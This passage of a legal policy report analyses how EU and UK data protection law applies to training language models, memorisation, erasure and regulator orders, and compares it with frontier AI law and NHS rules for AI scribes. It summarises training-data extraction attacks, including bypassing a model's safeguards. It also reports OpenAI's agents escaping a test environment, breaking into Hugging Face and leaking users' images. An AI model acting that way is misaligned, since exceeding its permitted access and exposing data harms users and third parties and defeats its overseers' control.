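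Using the data must also be necessary, meaning that no less intrusive method would work as well. The developer can reasonably argue that a model needs a lot of ordinary writing, including carers' forums if it will answer carers' questions. But the developer would struggle to explain why the model needs this man's name. The EDPB suggests replacing names and email addresses with fake ones, which it thinks may suit language models particularly well. The ICO also expects developers to explain why they couldn't use other sources, such as licensed text.

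However, Malcolm told the MPs and peers that removing more data sometimes makes a model more biased. If a developer removes every page that mentions dementia, its model may work badly for people with dementia.

The last step is to weigh the developer's interest against the interests of the people in the data. The post concerns the health of a vulnerable man who didn't write it and has no relationship with the developer. In 2014 neither he nor his daughter could reasonably have expected a company to train a chatbot on it. A line in the developer's privacy policy would not change that, since they had no reason to read it. In the developer's favour, the model may be useful to many people, including other carers, and may never repeat anything from the post.

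If the balance goes against the developer, it can add safeguards. The EDPB's examples include:

- leaving out websites on particularly sensitive subjects
- obeying the files in which websites refuse automated copying
- letting people put themselves on an opt-out list before collection starts
- waiting between collecting the data and training, so that people have time to object

Measures that the GDPR already requires don't count as extra safeguards in its legitimate interests test. A developer that copied every forum it could reach and kept the names would probably fail that test. A developer that replaced the names, left out health forums and honoured objections would have a decent case, but the European Data Protection Board leaves the decision to national authorities, which could disagree.

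### Health data in a scraped dataset

Using the father's diagnosis requires more than passing that test, because health is one of the GDPR's special categories of data, along with religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and several others. The law prohibits using such data unless an exception applies. One exception is explicit consent. Another covers data that the person has "manifestly made public", which the EU Court of Justice has interpreted to require a clear, deliberate act by that person. The father took no such step, because his daughter wrote the post.

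The same court ruled in a 2023 case about Meta that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under the prohibition unless an exception applies. Taken literally, this would make almost any large web scrape unlawful, since no filter will find every mention of somebody's illness in 15 trillion tokens. The EDPB repeated the rule in its opinion but did not analyse how developers could comply with it.

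In May 2025, the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram in the EU. A consumer organisation had asked for an urgent order after Meta announced the plan. The court accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest and found no method that would intrude less and work as well. Meta had told its users about the plan, and they could object or make their posts private.

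The court reasoned that users who posted publicly about their own health had made this special category data public themselves. For other people mentioned in posts, it held that the prohibition on processing such data would apply only once they asked Meta to remove the information. The Court of Justice had taken a similar approach to search engines, which also can't check every page in advance.

This reasoning is practical, but it puts the burden on people who may not know that anyone has written about them. The father would have to find the post, work out that it was used in training, and complain. The ruling also gives only limited support for web scraping, because it came in urgent proceedings, without a full trial, and Meta could notify its own users in a way that a company copying someone else's forum can't.

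### Access, objection and erasure after training

When the daughter finds out about the training run, she can ask the developer for a copy of the data it holds about her. If the developer kept the training text, it can search for her name, but the search will miss posts that identify her in other ways and may find other people with the same name. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which amended the UK GDPR, confirms that British controllers need only make a reasonable and proportionate search.

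A person whose data is used to build a model can object if the developer relies on legitimate interests as its legal basis. She must give reasons connected with her own situation, and the developer must then stop using the data unless it has compelling grounds to continue. If her objection succeeds, she can ask the developer to erase the data.

Erasing the post from the stored text is easy. It is much harder to remove its effect from the model, because training adjusted the same billions of weights in response to all the other text too. There is no entry for the post that an engineer could delete. The reliable solution is to train the model again without it. At the chip speed and $2-an-hour rent assumed earlier, that would cost about $50 million:

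3.6 × 10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 9 × 10^10 seconds, or 25 million chip-hours

No developer will do this for one forum post. A developer could instead leave the post out of the training data for its next model, but that helps only future users. It could try "unlearning", a short round of extra training meant to remove specific information from the model, though researchers have often recovered the supposedly removed information afterwards. Or it could filter mentions of the father out of the model's answers, but that wouldn't work on downloaded copies of the weights.

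Malcolm acknowledged this difficulty to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, saying regulators have to judge which "blocks, safeguards and filters" could give effect to the right to deletion. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI*, a legal commentary, calls the right to object "largely theoretical" after training. The waiting period before training is therefore more valuable than any right people can use afterwards, provided they know about the period in time.

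### Whether the model itself contains personal data

The daughter's right to erasure covers the weights only if they contain her personal data. If they do, anyone who stores or runs the model, including a hospital that downloads an open-weight version, may have duties towards her. If they don't, the developer's duties for the finished model cover only what people type into it and what it produces.

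The Hamburg data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that a large language model stores no personal data. Training turns tokens into numbers that describe how the tokens relate to one another. On this view, the weights hold general patterns of language, from which the model composes a new answer each time. An answer can be personal data, and people can exercise their rights against the company that produces it, but they have no rights over the model itself. The authority knew that researchers had extracted training text from models, but thought this didn't change the legal conclusion because such attacks generally took too much effort.

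Five months later, the EDPB rejected the general rule. It said that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if they no longer resemble the original text. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if, for every person in the training data, it is very unlikely that someone could extract the person's data directly from the model or that a user could obtain them through queries, even by accident. The test takes account of all methods that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

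National authorities have to apply this test to each model. They can accept less testing for a model that only a company's employees can access than for one anybody can download. If the developer's documents don't show that its anonymisation works, an authority can find that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance.

In September 2025, the EU Court of Justice held in *EDPS v SRB* that coded data are not necessarily personal data for everyone. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank, replaced their names with codes and sent the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The data were personal for the SRB, which could link the codes to names, but might not be for a recipient with no reasonable means of doing so.

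A hospital could use this ruling to argue that a model's weights are not personal data in its hands, even if they are for the developer, which still has the training text. This argument would work for information that nobody can link to a person without the original records. It wouldn't work if the model had memorised the forum post, because anyone who extracted the post could read the father's name in it.

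### How much training text comes back out

The dispute therefore depends partly on how often models reproduce their training data. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated 600,000 samples of text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They checked the 1,800 that seemed most likely to be copied and found that 604 came word for word from its training data. Of these, 78 contained people's names or contact details.

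Two years later, Milad Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked ChatGPT by asking it to repeat a single word forever. The model sometimes stopped repeating the word and began to output training text. For about $200, they extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages. Nearly 17% of the outputs they tested contained memorised personal details, such as phone numbers and email addresses. OpenAI's safety training had hidden this memorised text from ordinary users without removing it from the model.

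Recent experiments have mostly used books, because researchers can easily check the results. A. Feder Cooper and colleagues (2025) gave Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model, short passages from the first Harry Potter novel and calculated the chance that it would continue with exactly the next 50 tokens. This is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to each token. To reach one half, the model has to be almost certain every time:

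0.986^50 ≈ 0.5

The model's chance was at least that high for about 42% of the book. In January 2026, a team including Cooper reported similar results for hosted models. They recovered nearly the whole novel from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards, and about three-quarters of it from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro without having to bypass any. They recovered only about 4% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

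A famous novel is a poor guide to a forum post, since the web contains countless copies of it, and models memorise repeated text far more readily. John Morris and colleagues estimated in 2025 that models of the GPT type can memorise about 3.6 bits of information per parameter. For the 400-billion-parameter model, that comes to about 180 gigabytes, or a tenth of a bit for each training token:

(4 × 10^11 × 3.6) ÷ (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 0.1

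A model is far too small to hold all its training text word for word, so most of that text can't be recovered from it. A post that appeared once in 2014 probably can't be recovered unless other websites copied it.

However, a model has to meet the EDPB's test for every person in its training data. Large models can readily give a prime minister's birthplace, which is personal data that appeared many times in the training text, so it is hard to see how any leading language model could count as anonymous. Hamburg's view is more convincing for the typical person in the dataset than for public figures, or for anyone whose details appear on hundreds of pages.

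In copyright law, courts have divided over the related question of whether a model's weights contain copies of its training data. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they had memorised. A week earlier, the High Court in London had held that the image model Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy, because it did not store the pictures used to train it. Neither ruling decides what counts as personal data.

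### What a regulator can order

According to the EDPB, an authority that finds a model was trained unlawfully can fine the developer, temporarily restrict its use of the data, or make it erase the data it used unlawfully. If erasing part of the dataset isn't possible, the authority can order the developer to delete the whole dataset or the model itself. The order has to be proportionate, so the authority should consider how serious the breach was and whether retraining the model would fix it.

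The largest fines are 4% of worldwide annual turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher. For the earlier example of a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $800 million, more than under the AI Act. The ICO can impose similar maximum fines. Under the 2025 Act, it can also compel witnesses to answer questions and make a company pay for an outside expert's technical report, which Malcolm said would let it "look under the hood" of models.

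No European or British regulator appears to have ordered a company to delete a large language model. However, in 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, made the photo app Everalbum delete smaller models that it had built from users' pictures to recognize faces.

Italy's data protection authority has taken the strongest action against a language model. In March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later, after giving users more information and adding a form for objecting to the use of their data in training. In December 2024 the authority announced a €15 million fine. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate lawful basis, had not told people enough about it, and had failed to report a data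 breach. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month public information campaign.

OpenAI appealed, and in March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the decision, which had imposed the best-known European fine for training a language model. The temporary ban had more effect on OpenAI's behaviour than the fine, perhaps because it immediately cut off Italian users' access to ChatGPT.

In August 2024, Ireland's data protection authority went to the High Court to stop X using Europeans' public posts to train the chatbot Grok. X was not fined but agreed not to use the disputed posts. A month later, the authority asked the EDPB for its opinion on AI models.

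### Whether unlawful training taints later use

Suppose an authority finds that the developer had no lawful basis for using the carers' forum. By then, thousands of organisations may be using the model. The EDPB distinguishes three situations, according to who runs the model and whether it still contains personal data:

| Situation | Effect on later use, according to the EDPB |
|---|---|
| The same developer runs a model that still contains personal data | The earlier breach may make later use unlawful, depending on the case. An order to delete the data also stops the developer from using them later. |
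| Another organisation runs a model that still contains personal data | That organisation must make an appropriate check on whether the developer trained the model lawfully. |
| The developer made the model truly anonymous before anyone used it | The GDPR doesn't apply to running the model, so the earlier breach has no effect. It still applies to any new personal data that users enter. |

In the second situation, a deployer should check where the training data came from and whether an authority or court has found a breach. It should check more carefully if using the model poses greater risks to the people in the training data. The duty is modest because most deployers can find out little about a training set beyond what the developer publishes. But an organisation that kept using a model after a widely reported ruling could hardly claim that it didn't know about the breach.

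Hamburg's data protection authority thinks that models contain no personal data, and therefore that unlawful training can't make it unlawful for someone else to use the finished model. For a deployer, this is the most important practical difference between its position and the EDPB's. The EDPB's opinion should carry more weight with authorities across the EU, although only the Court of Justice can settle the point.

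### The EU's proposed changes

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU technology law. A new Article 88c would confirm that developers can rely on legitimate interests to train and run AI. A summary by the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, lists safeguards in the proposal, including greater transparency and an unconditional right to object. People would no longer have to give reasons related to their own situation when they object.

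The EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor saw no need for the new article in their joint opinion of February 2026. According to the slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, the two bodies wanted more clarity on the balancing test and the right to object if legislators kept the article. In April the governments also seemed to oppose it, based on a draft described in Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*.

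On 21 October the governments agreed a negotiating position, announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), that restored the provision as Article 88bis. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus* that developers would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people whose data they use. They would also have to provide safeguards and respect the existing right to object, whichever lawful basis they used.

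The governments would allow special category data that remains in a training set by accident. Developers could not collect such data deliberately, and would have to delete any they found. If deletion was technically impossible, they would have to stop the data from appearing in the model's answers or reaching third parties. This would solve the problem of the father's diagnosis much as the Cologne court did, but would leave less of the burden on him.

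White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the governments refused to narrow the definition of personal data but would write a version of the *SRB* ruling into the GDPR. Coded data would not be personal data for a recipient who couldn't identify the people behind them, but would become personal again if that recipient passed them to someone who could. Under the same text, the duty to report a data breach to an authority would apply only if the breach was likely to pose a high risk to people, and the deadline would rise from 72 hours to 96.

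The campaign group noyb, which has brought many cases against technology companies, calls the AI provision a "digital expropriation". It argues in its *AI* article that the provision would let companies use almost any personal data "in the context of AI", including decades-old posts by people who were never their customers, and that the safeguards only repeat existing law.

This goes too far if Cornelißen describes the text correctly, because legitimate interests include a balancing test that a developer can fail. Applying the right to object to every lawful basis would also go beyond the present rules. But noyb is right that the change favors developers, because an authority will find it harder to rule against them once the GDPR names AI training as a legitimate interest. The governments also appear to have dropped the unconditional right to object, which would have been the most useful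 protection for the daughter.

Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, but noyb counts Germany among the countries that supported it. Rudl's account is more specific and gives some of the German government's reasons.

The European Parliament expects to agree its own position in February 2027, and it can negotiate with the governments only after that. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, found that the Parliament's political groups were still far apart in October. Developers will therefore have to work under the present GDPR well into 2027.

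### The UK's changes

Britain has already reformed its law through the Data (Use and Access) Act, which passed in June 2025. Most of the Act's data protection changes took effect in February 2026. The Act did not create a special permission for AI training. It lets controllers skip the balancing test for a short list of purposes, such as preventing crime and protecting vulnerable people, but training a commercial model isn't one of them. The developer would still have to justify its use of the forum post under much the same three-step test as before.

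The Act's definition of scientific research might help a developer more, because it includes privately funded commercial work that can reasonably count as scientific. Controllers doing such research are exempt from some of the usual rules if they protect the people whose data they use. An AI company could plausibly claim these exemptions for experiments with new training methods, but the claim would be weaker for a routine training run that produces a chatbot for sale.

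The Act also relaxes the rules on decisions made entirely by software, though Malcolm stressed that safeguards remain central. It requires the ICO to produce a code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which the ICO was still scoping in February 2026. The ICO's existing guidance covers fairness and bias in AI, and its December 2024 position on scraping remains the most direct British statement on training. In that position, the ICO expects developers to be much more open about the data they collect, but it doesn't settle how a person can have information removed from a model that has already learned it.

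## How data protection and frontier AI rules differ in practice

A developer that trains a very large model on text from the web usually has to obey both data protection law and frontier AI law. The two have limited overlap because data protection law applies to the use of personal data, while frontier AI law applies to models based on their size or capability.

| | Data protection law (EU and UK GDPR) | Frontier AI law (EU AI Act; California, New York and Illinois) |
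|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any use of personal data | Training compute, plus revenue for most duties in the US states; the EU can also designate a model |
| Interest protected | People's control over information about them, and other rights that its use affects | Public safety, mainly against rare and very large harms; the EU also covers health and fundamental rights |
| Duty holder | Controllers and, to a lesser extent, processors, whether they build a model or use it | The developer |
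| Timing | From collecting the data until deleting them | Mostly at release, with some duties during training and internal use |
| Evidence required | Records showing a lawful basis, necessity and safeguards; a written impact assessment for high-risk uses | A safety framework and risk assessments, or summaries of them |
| Regulator | National data protection authorities, including the ICO | The AI Office; state attorneys general and the agencies that receive reports |
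| Rights of individuals | Access, objection, erasure, complaint and compensation | Almost none, though some employees have whistleblower protection |
| Sanctions | Fines of up to 4% of turnover or €20 million; orders to stop using data or delete them | EU: up to 3% or €15 million, and restriction or withdrawal. States: up to $1 million, or $3 million for later violations in New York and Illinois |

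The GDPR gives individuals far more legal recourse than California's SB 53 does. The daughter in the carers' forum example could complain to the ICO or sue for compensation herself. Under SB 53, only the state's attorney general can take a developer to court over its safety duties, so someone injured by a frontier model would have to rely on ordinary negligence law.

California's legislators are addressing frontier AI and data protection in separate bills. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes several introduced in December. AB 1 would make developers assess severe risks before using a model internally, and would let the state's Office of Emergency Services suspend a model's training. AB 11 would ban companies from selling or sharing people's health information and other sensitive data, and AB 25 would limit the use of workers' data to train AI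 that could replace them.

### A dangerous model and a leaky one

Suppose a large company trains a general-purpose model with 1.06 × 10^26 FLOP, just over California's threshold, and uses no personal data. It trains the model on machine-generated text, computer code without the programmers' names, and old books by and about people who have died. Tests then show that the model gives a novice a lot of help growing a dangerous virus.

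Frontier AI law applies in full. The developer must notify the European Commission, publish a safety framework and summarise the test results when it releases the model, and the Commission could restrict the model in the EU. The GDPR doesn't apply to the training run or the weights. It applies once somebody enters personal data or connects the model to patient records, but even then it doesn't cover the virus. If somebody asks for help with a pathogen, the only personal data in the request may be their own, and the GDPR would protect them.

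Now suppose a start-up trains a model with 1 billion parameters on 2 million hospital letters, about a billion tokens in all:

6 × 10^9 × 10^9 = 6 × 10^18 FLOP

That is less than 1/16,000 of the EU's lower threshold for a general-purpose model. At the chip speed and price assumed earlier, one chip could do it in about four hours for $8. No frontier law requires the start-up to test the model, publish anything or report an incident, even if the model reveals a patient's HIV diagnosis to a stranger.

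The small model might well memorise the letters it was trained on. At an estimated 3.6 bits of memory per parameter, it could hold about 3.6 bits for each training token, compared with a tenth of a bit for the 400-billion-parameter model. It is therefore much more capable of memorising its training data than the larger model, although it would not help someone grow a virus.

The GDPR applies as soon as the start-up receives the letters. The start-up needs a lawful basis and an exception to the ban on processing health data, and it must assess the risks in writing before it processes the letters. If it breaks these rules, a regulator could order it to delete the letters and perhaps the model.

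However, if the start-up made the letters truly anonymous before training, the GDPR would no longer apply to the training. The model could still draft a letter with the wrong dose. Medical device law might cover that error, but frontier AI law wouldn't.

### The images that OpenAI's agents posted

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents in its research environment had posted ChatGPT users' images to image-hosting sites. It had found 53 instances so far, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). The links weren't publicly listed. OpenAI had got the hosting companies to remove most of the images and was still working on the rest. *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* (Mills, 2026) calls this the first publicly known case of the company's agents mishandling user data.

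OpenAI was reviewing its agents' past activity because of a worse incident in July, when its models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents had posted the images before OpenAI added safeguards in response to that break-in.

The 53 user images that OpenAI's agents leaked came from the company's training data. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites*, OpenAI removes account details from such data, then uses a filter to remove names, contact details and account numbers. OpenAI said it couldn't link the images to user accounts. It excludes business customers' data from training unless an administrator opts in.

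OpenAI declined to say when the agents posted the images or whether they showed real people, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026) says it is unclear whether the 53 cases are single images or users who may each have uploaded several.

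The reports also disagree about consent. The Brussels Times writes that the users had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data, whereas Mills writes that they had not opted out. Mills' version fits better with the Reuters account, in which ChatGPT consumers have to opt out of training. The difference matters in Europe because leaving a setting unchanged doesn't count as consent under the GDPR. OpenAI would need another lawful basis, most likely legitimate interests.

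### A breach notice and an incident report

The GDPR covers the leak only if some of the images were personal data and OpenAI's use of them fell within the law's territorial scope. An AI-generated picture of a dragon would not normally be personal data. A photograph of a recognisable face usually is, and so is a photographed clinic letter if the filter missed the patient's name. OpenAI's inability to link an image to an account protects only the uploader, and the image may show somebody else, such as the uploader's child.

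If the images were personal data, posting them was a personal data breach, because the GDPR's definition includes accidental disclosure. OpenAI would have had 72 hours to notify the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC), its lead regulator in the EU, and would have had to notify the ICO separately about any British users. Neither OpenAI nor the regulators appear to have said publicly whether the company filed either notice. Since OpenAI hasn't said when it found the images, outsiders can't tell whether the deadline passed before the public announcement.

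| | GDPR breach notice | Frontier incident report |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data, or unauthorised access to them | US states: physical harm, catastrophe or dangerous deception. EU: a wider list of serious harms |
| Small incidents | Reportable, unless a risk to people's rights is unlikely | Usually exempt |
| Deadline | 72 hours after the controller becomes aware of the breach | 72 hours or 15 days in the states; 2 to 15 days under the EU Code |
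| Recipient | Data protection authority | A state agency or the AI Office |
| People affected | The controller must tell them if the risk to them is high | No duty to tell them |

On the known facts, OpenAI did not have to report the images to California, because nobody was injured and there is no sign that the agents deceived the company in a dangerous way. The New York and Illinois laws would not require a report either, once they take effect.

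The EU position is harder to work out. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU law "intended to protect fundamental rights". Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so a GDPR breach caused by an agent could in theory require a second report to the AI Office. In 2025 draft guidance on a similar duty for high-risk AI systems, the European Commission limited this category of incident to significant interference with rights on a large scale. Fifty-three images probably wouldn't qualify, unless they were unusually sensitive.

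It is also disputed whether the AI Act covers a model that has never been released. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question in October, after the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their agents' break-ins. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying that report, says officials had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that formal investigations into the attacks on Hugging Face and three other firms could open in December. These investigations could settle how far the Act covers testing and internal use.

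OpenAI's reporting to the AI Office has been uneven so far. It disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that this incident was reportable under the Act, but they warn that future incidents may not be. The Commission told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another security incident, known as "RubyGems" (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Euractiv notes that the Act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before it has to be reported.

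In another case, agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts to a dormant German-language wiki. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* that this does not fit cleanly into the EU Code's categories of security breach or serious harm. It might not be a GDPR breach either, if the agents exposed nobody's data.

When both duties apply, the developer must report the same event to authorities that need different facts. A data protection authority needs to know roughly how many people the breach affected and how the exposure could harm them. The AI Office needs to know what the model did and why the safeguards failed. A company can't delay the breach notice until it understands the model's behaviour, but the GDPR lets it supply details in stages. The Commission's original Digital Omnibus proposal included a shared portal for GDPR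 notices and several kinds of cybersecurity report, but not for incidents under the AI Act.

The GDPR only partly fixes the gap in the earlier hospital example, where the state laws didn't require the developer to tell the hospital about the break-in. The hospital is the controller of the records the agent read, so it would have to report the breach, but it can't report a break-in it doesn't know about. If the developer processed data for the hospital, the GDPR would require the developer to tell the hospital without undue delay. A developer with no contract with the hospital has no equally clear duty to do so.

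### Keeping logs for safety and erasing them for privacy

OpenAI could investigate its agents' past behaviour only because it had kept the records. *OpenAI rogue agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users* (Oreskovic, 2026) quotes Sam Altman describing "petabytes of agent activity logs" (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). The company has been working backwards through these logs, month by month, from the Hugging Face break-in.

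The same logs can contain a lot of personal data, including what users typed and whatever the agent read while it worked. The GDPR sets no fixed time limit for keeping this data, but a controller may keep it in identifiable form only as long as the controller's purpose requires.

Suppose the developer in the hospital example had deleted its logs after 30 days. The agent broke in on 20 January, so the record would have disappeared on 19 February, ten days before the engineer looked. The company would not have found or reported the break-in. Keeping every log for five years would avoid this, but it would also create an enormous store of private conversations that a thief or another badly supervised agent could find.

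Once a company has identified an incident, the conflict between keeping records and erasing personal data is fairly easy to resolve. The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to document serious incidents, and the right to erasure has exceptions for data that a company must keep under EU or national law or needs for legal claims. Under the Code of Practice, signatories keep their incident records for at least five years, subject to other EU law.

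These exceptions help much less with logs that nobody has checked, because the company doesn't know which ones contain an incident. It has to justify keeping all of them, probably on the basis of its legitimate interest in security, and explain why it keeps them for, say, 90 days rather than 30. It can't rely on American law instead, because the exception for legal duties doesn't cover duties under a Californian statute.

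An American court order has already caused a conflict like this. In May 2025 a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had asked it to erase. The New York Times and other publishers wanted them as evidence in copyright cases. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but its duty to keep new conversations lasted until late September.

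A sensible compromise would be for the developer to keep complete logs for a short period and scan them automatically before deleting anything. It could save the full record of any suspicious run. For other runs, it could delete the users' words and keep only the agent's actions, such as commands run and websites contacted. This would miss some incidents, because some actions look alarming only when you know what the user asked for.

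Removing identities can also make it harder to notify people when something goes wrong. OpenAI stripped the account details from its training images to protect users, but that apparently left it unable to tell the affected users that an agent had posted their pictures. The GDPR doesn't require a company to keep identifying details just to contact people later. If the risk is high and contacting people individually would take disproportionate effort, the company can make a public announcement instead. That is a poor substitute for a direct message, since nobody reading OpenAI's announcement could know whether their image was among the 53.

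Keeping users' images out of reach of experimental agents with internet access is a more basic precaution that serves both privacy and safety.

### What delayed models in Europe

Data protection law has also affected when Europeans get new models more than frontier AI law has. The best evidence is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026), a study by the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) of 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these releases, 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all. For the UK, the figure was 7%.

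The researchers searched public sources for the most likely cause of each delay or non-release. They found 68 cases. This total seems to count a model twice if it was delayed or not released in both markets, since 11% and 7% of 375 are about 41 and 26, which add up to nearly 68.

| Main cause | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 56 | 82% |
| Other factors, such as limited computing capacity, language support or an unready product | 9 | 13% |
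| Neither group | 3 | 4% |

Within the regulatory group, data protection law appeared to be the main barrier, especially where it concerned training on personal data. Figueiredo (2026) interprets the results the same way in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI*.

GovAI tentatively identifies regulation as the primary cause in those 56 cases, though not necessarily the only one. Outsiders can't see how a company made its decision. The company has a reason to blame the law publicly if it is arguing with a regulator, or to hide that its product isn't ready. The figure of 56 is therefore much less certain than the count of late releases, which mostly depends on comparing dates.

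Meta had the highest rates, with about 26% of its releases late or missing in the EU and about 15% in the UK. Models that handle images, audio or live video seemed to face greater barriers than text models. In 2024, for example, Meta said it would withhold its upcoming multimodal Llama models from the EU because of regulatory uncertainty.

The percentages give equal weight to minor models and flagships, so they may exaggerate what Europeans missed. Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on Epoch AI's capabilities index at the time. The EU waited for such a model once, when Claude 3 Opus took 71 days to become available there through Anthropic's website. European software developers could still build on the model from the day of its American release.

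The researchers think the EU had more delays than Britain, despite their similar data protection laws, because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. Google's chatbot Bard, for example, opened to British and American users in March 2023 but reached the EU only in July, after the Irish DPC had complained of receiving too little information and Google had changed its transparency and user controls.

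A delay like that disadvantages users, but it may also mean the law is working as intended. On 4 December 2026 the DPC announced that several technology companies had planned to train models on private messages that people's AI agents could read. According to AI Policy Log's *Irish DPC* (2026), the companies have committed not to do so. The DPC secured this commitment before the training took place and without a licensing law. If the companies had released their products later in Europe as a result, a study of release dates would have shown only the delay.

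GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release, but its study had little chance of finding any. The Act's duties on general-purpose models applied for only the last ten of the 96 months studied, and models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission couldn't enforce the duties until after the study period. Companies may have released models on time because the rules were easy to meet, or because nobody could yet fine them for breaking the rules.

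In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model from the EU or the UK, though they limited a few models, such as Mythos, to selected organisations. The researchers suggest that US national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation, citing the American export controls on Mythos and Fable. This weakens the argument that a new AI law would put Britain's access at risk, since most of the regulatory delays came from a kind of law Britain already has.

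## What remains uncertain for health and social care providers

Hospitals and care agencies usually use frontier models through another company's product. Frontier AI law applies to the model's developer. Hospitals and care agencies must follow health and care rules, most of which predate these models.

Suppose the software firm that made the note-drafting tool for care homes now sells it to an NHS hospital, and later to an agency whose workers visit people at home in England. The tool converts a spoken conversation to text and drafts a note. The NHS calls products like this ambient scribes, or ambient voice technology. The firm's tool uses the hosted 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples, so what a patient says goes from the hospital to the firm and then to the model's developer.

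### When a hospital scribe is a medical device

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in Great Britain, including software. Software counts as a device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. The manufacturer's instructions, labels and advertising determine the intended purpose, so two identical products can have different legal status. MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), guidance published on 29 July, applies this test to scribes:

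| What the scribe does | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| Transcribes or summarises a conversation for a clinician to check | No |
| Drafts a discharge letter from the conversation and the patient's record | No |
| Suggests clinical codes for conditions that somebody named aloud | No |
| Only summarises, but the manufacturer advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning" | Yes |
| Offers "insights" with suggested diagnoses, alongside a disclaimer | Yes |
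| Orders follow-up tests without a clinician's approval | Yes |

A disclaimer such as "not for diagnosis" doesn't help a manufacturer that makes medical claims elsewhere, even in a sales presentation. If an AI scribe is a medical device, its risk class determines who checks it. For class I devices, manufacturers themselves declare that they comply. A tool that supplies decisive information for a diagnosis, such as the probability that a patient has a disease, belongs in class IIa and needs a certificate from an independent body.

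The test depends on the product's purpose, which is a poor guide to how much harm a mistake could do. If a summary gives a drug dose as 50 mg instead of 15 mg, the patient could be hurt as badly as by a wrong diagnosis. The MHRA responds that a clinician reviews the summary before using it.

Before July, a supplier had to register its AI scribe as a class I device to join NHS England's supplier list, according to the Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that the new guidance dismayed doctors and patient advocates, who object that it relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products without training to do so.

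Class I registration was a weak check because manufacturers certified themselves, so losing it matters less than losing the duties that apply after sale. The manufacturer of a medical device must monitor its product and report serious incidents to the MHRA, including ones that might have led to death or serious harm but didn't. The maker of an AI scribe that isn't a medical device has no such duty.

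The EU and the United States also leave most note-taking tools out of their strictest rules. Under the EU AI Act, AI in a medical device counts as high-risk if the device needs outside certification. Amendments in 2026 postponed the duties for such products by a year, to 2 August 2028. They also moved the start date for high-risk uses outside regulated products, such as deciding who qualifies for publicly funded care, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. A tool that only writes notes normally falls into neither high-risk group.

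Since 2016, American law has excluded purely administrative healthcare software from the definition of a medical device. It also excludes some software that suggests diagnoses, if a clinician can review the reasons for its suggestions and doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

### NHS safety standards

An AI scribe that isn't a medical device must still meet NHS clinical safety standards. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* describes two, DCB0129 and DCB0160. DCB0129 requires the supplier to work out how its product could harm patients and to write a safety case explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. DCB0160 requires the hospital to do the same for its own use of the product, because a tool that is safe in a quiet clinic may be unsafe in a noisy emergency department.

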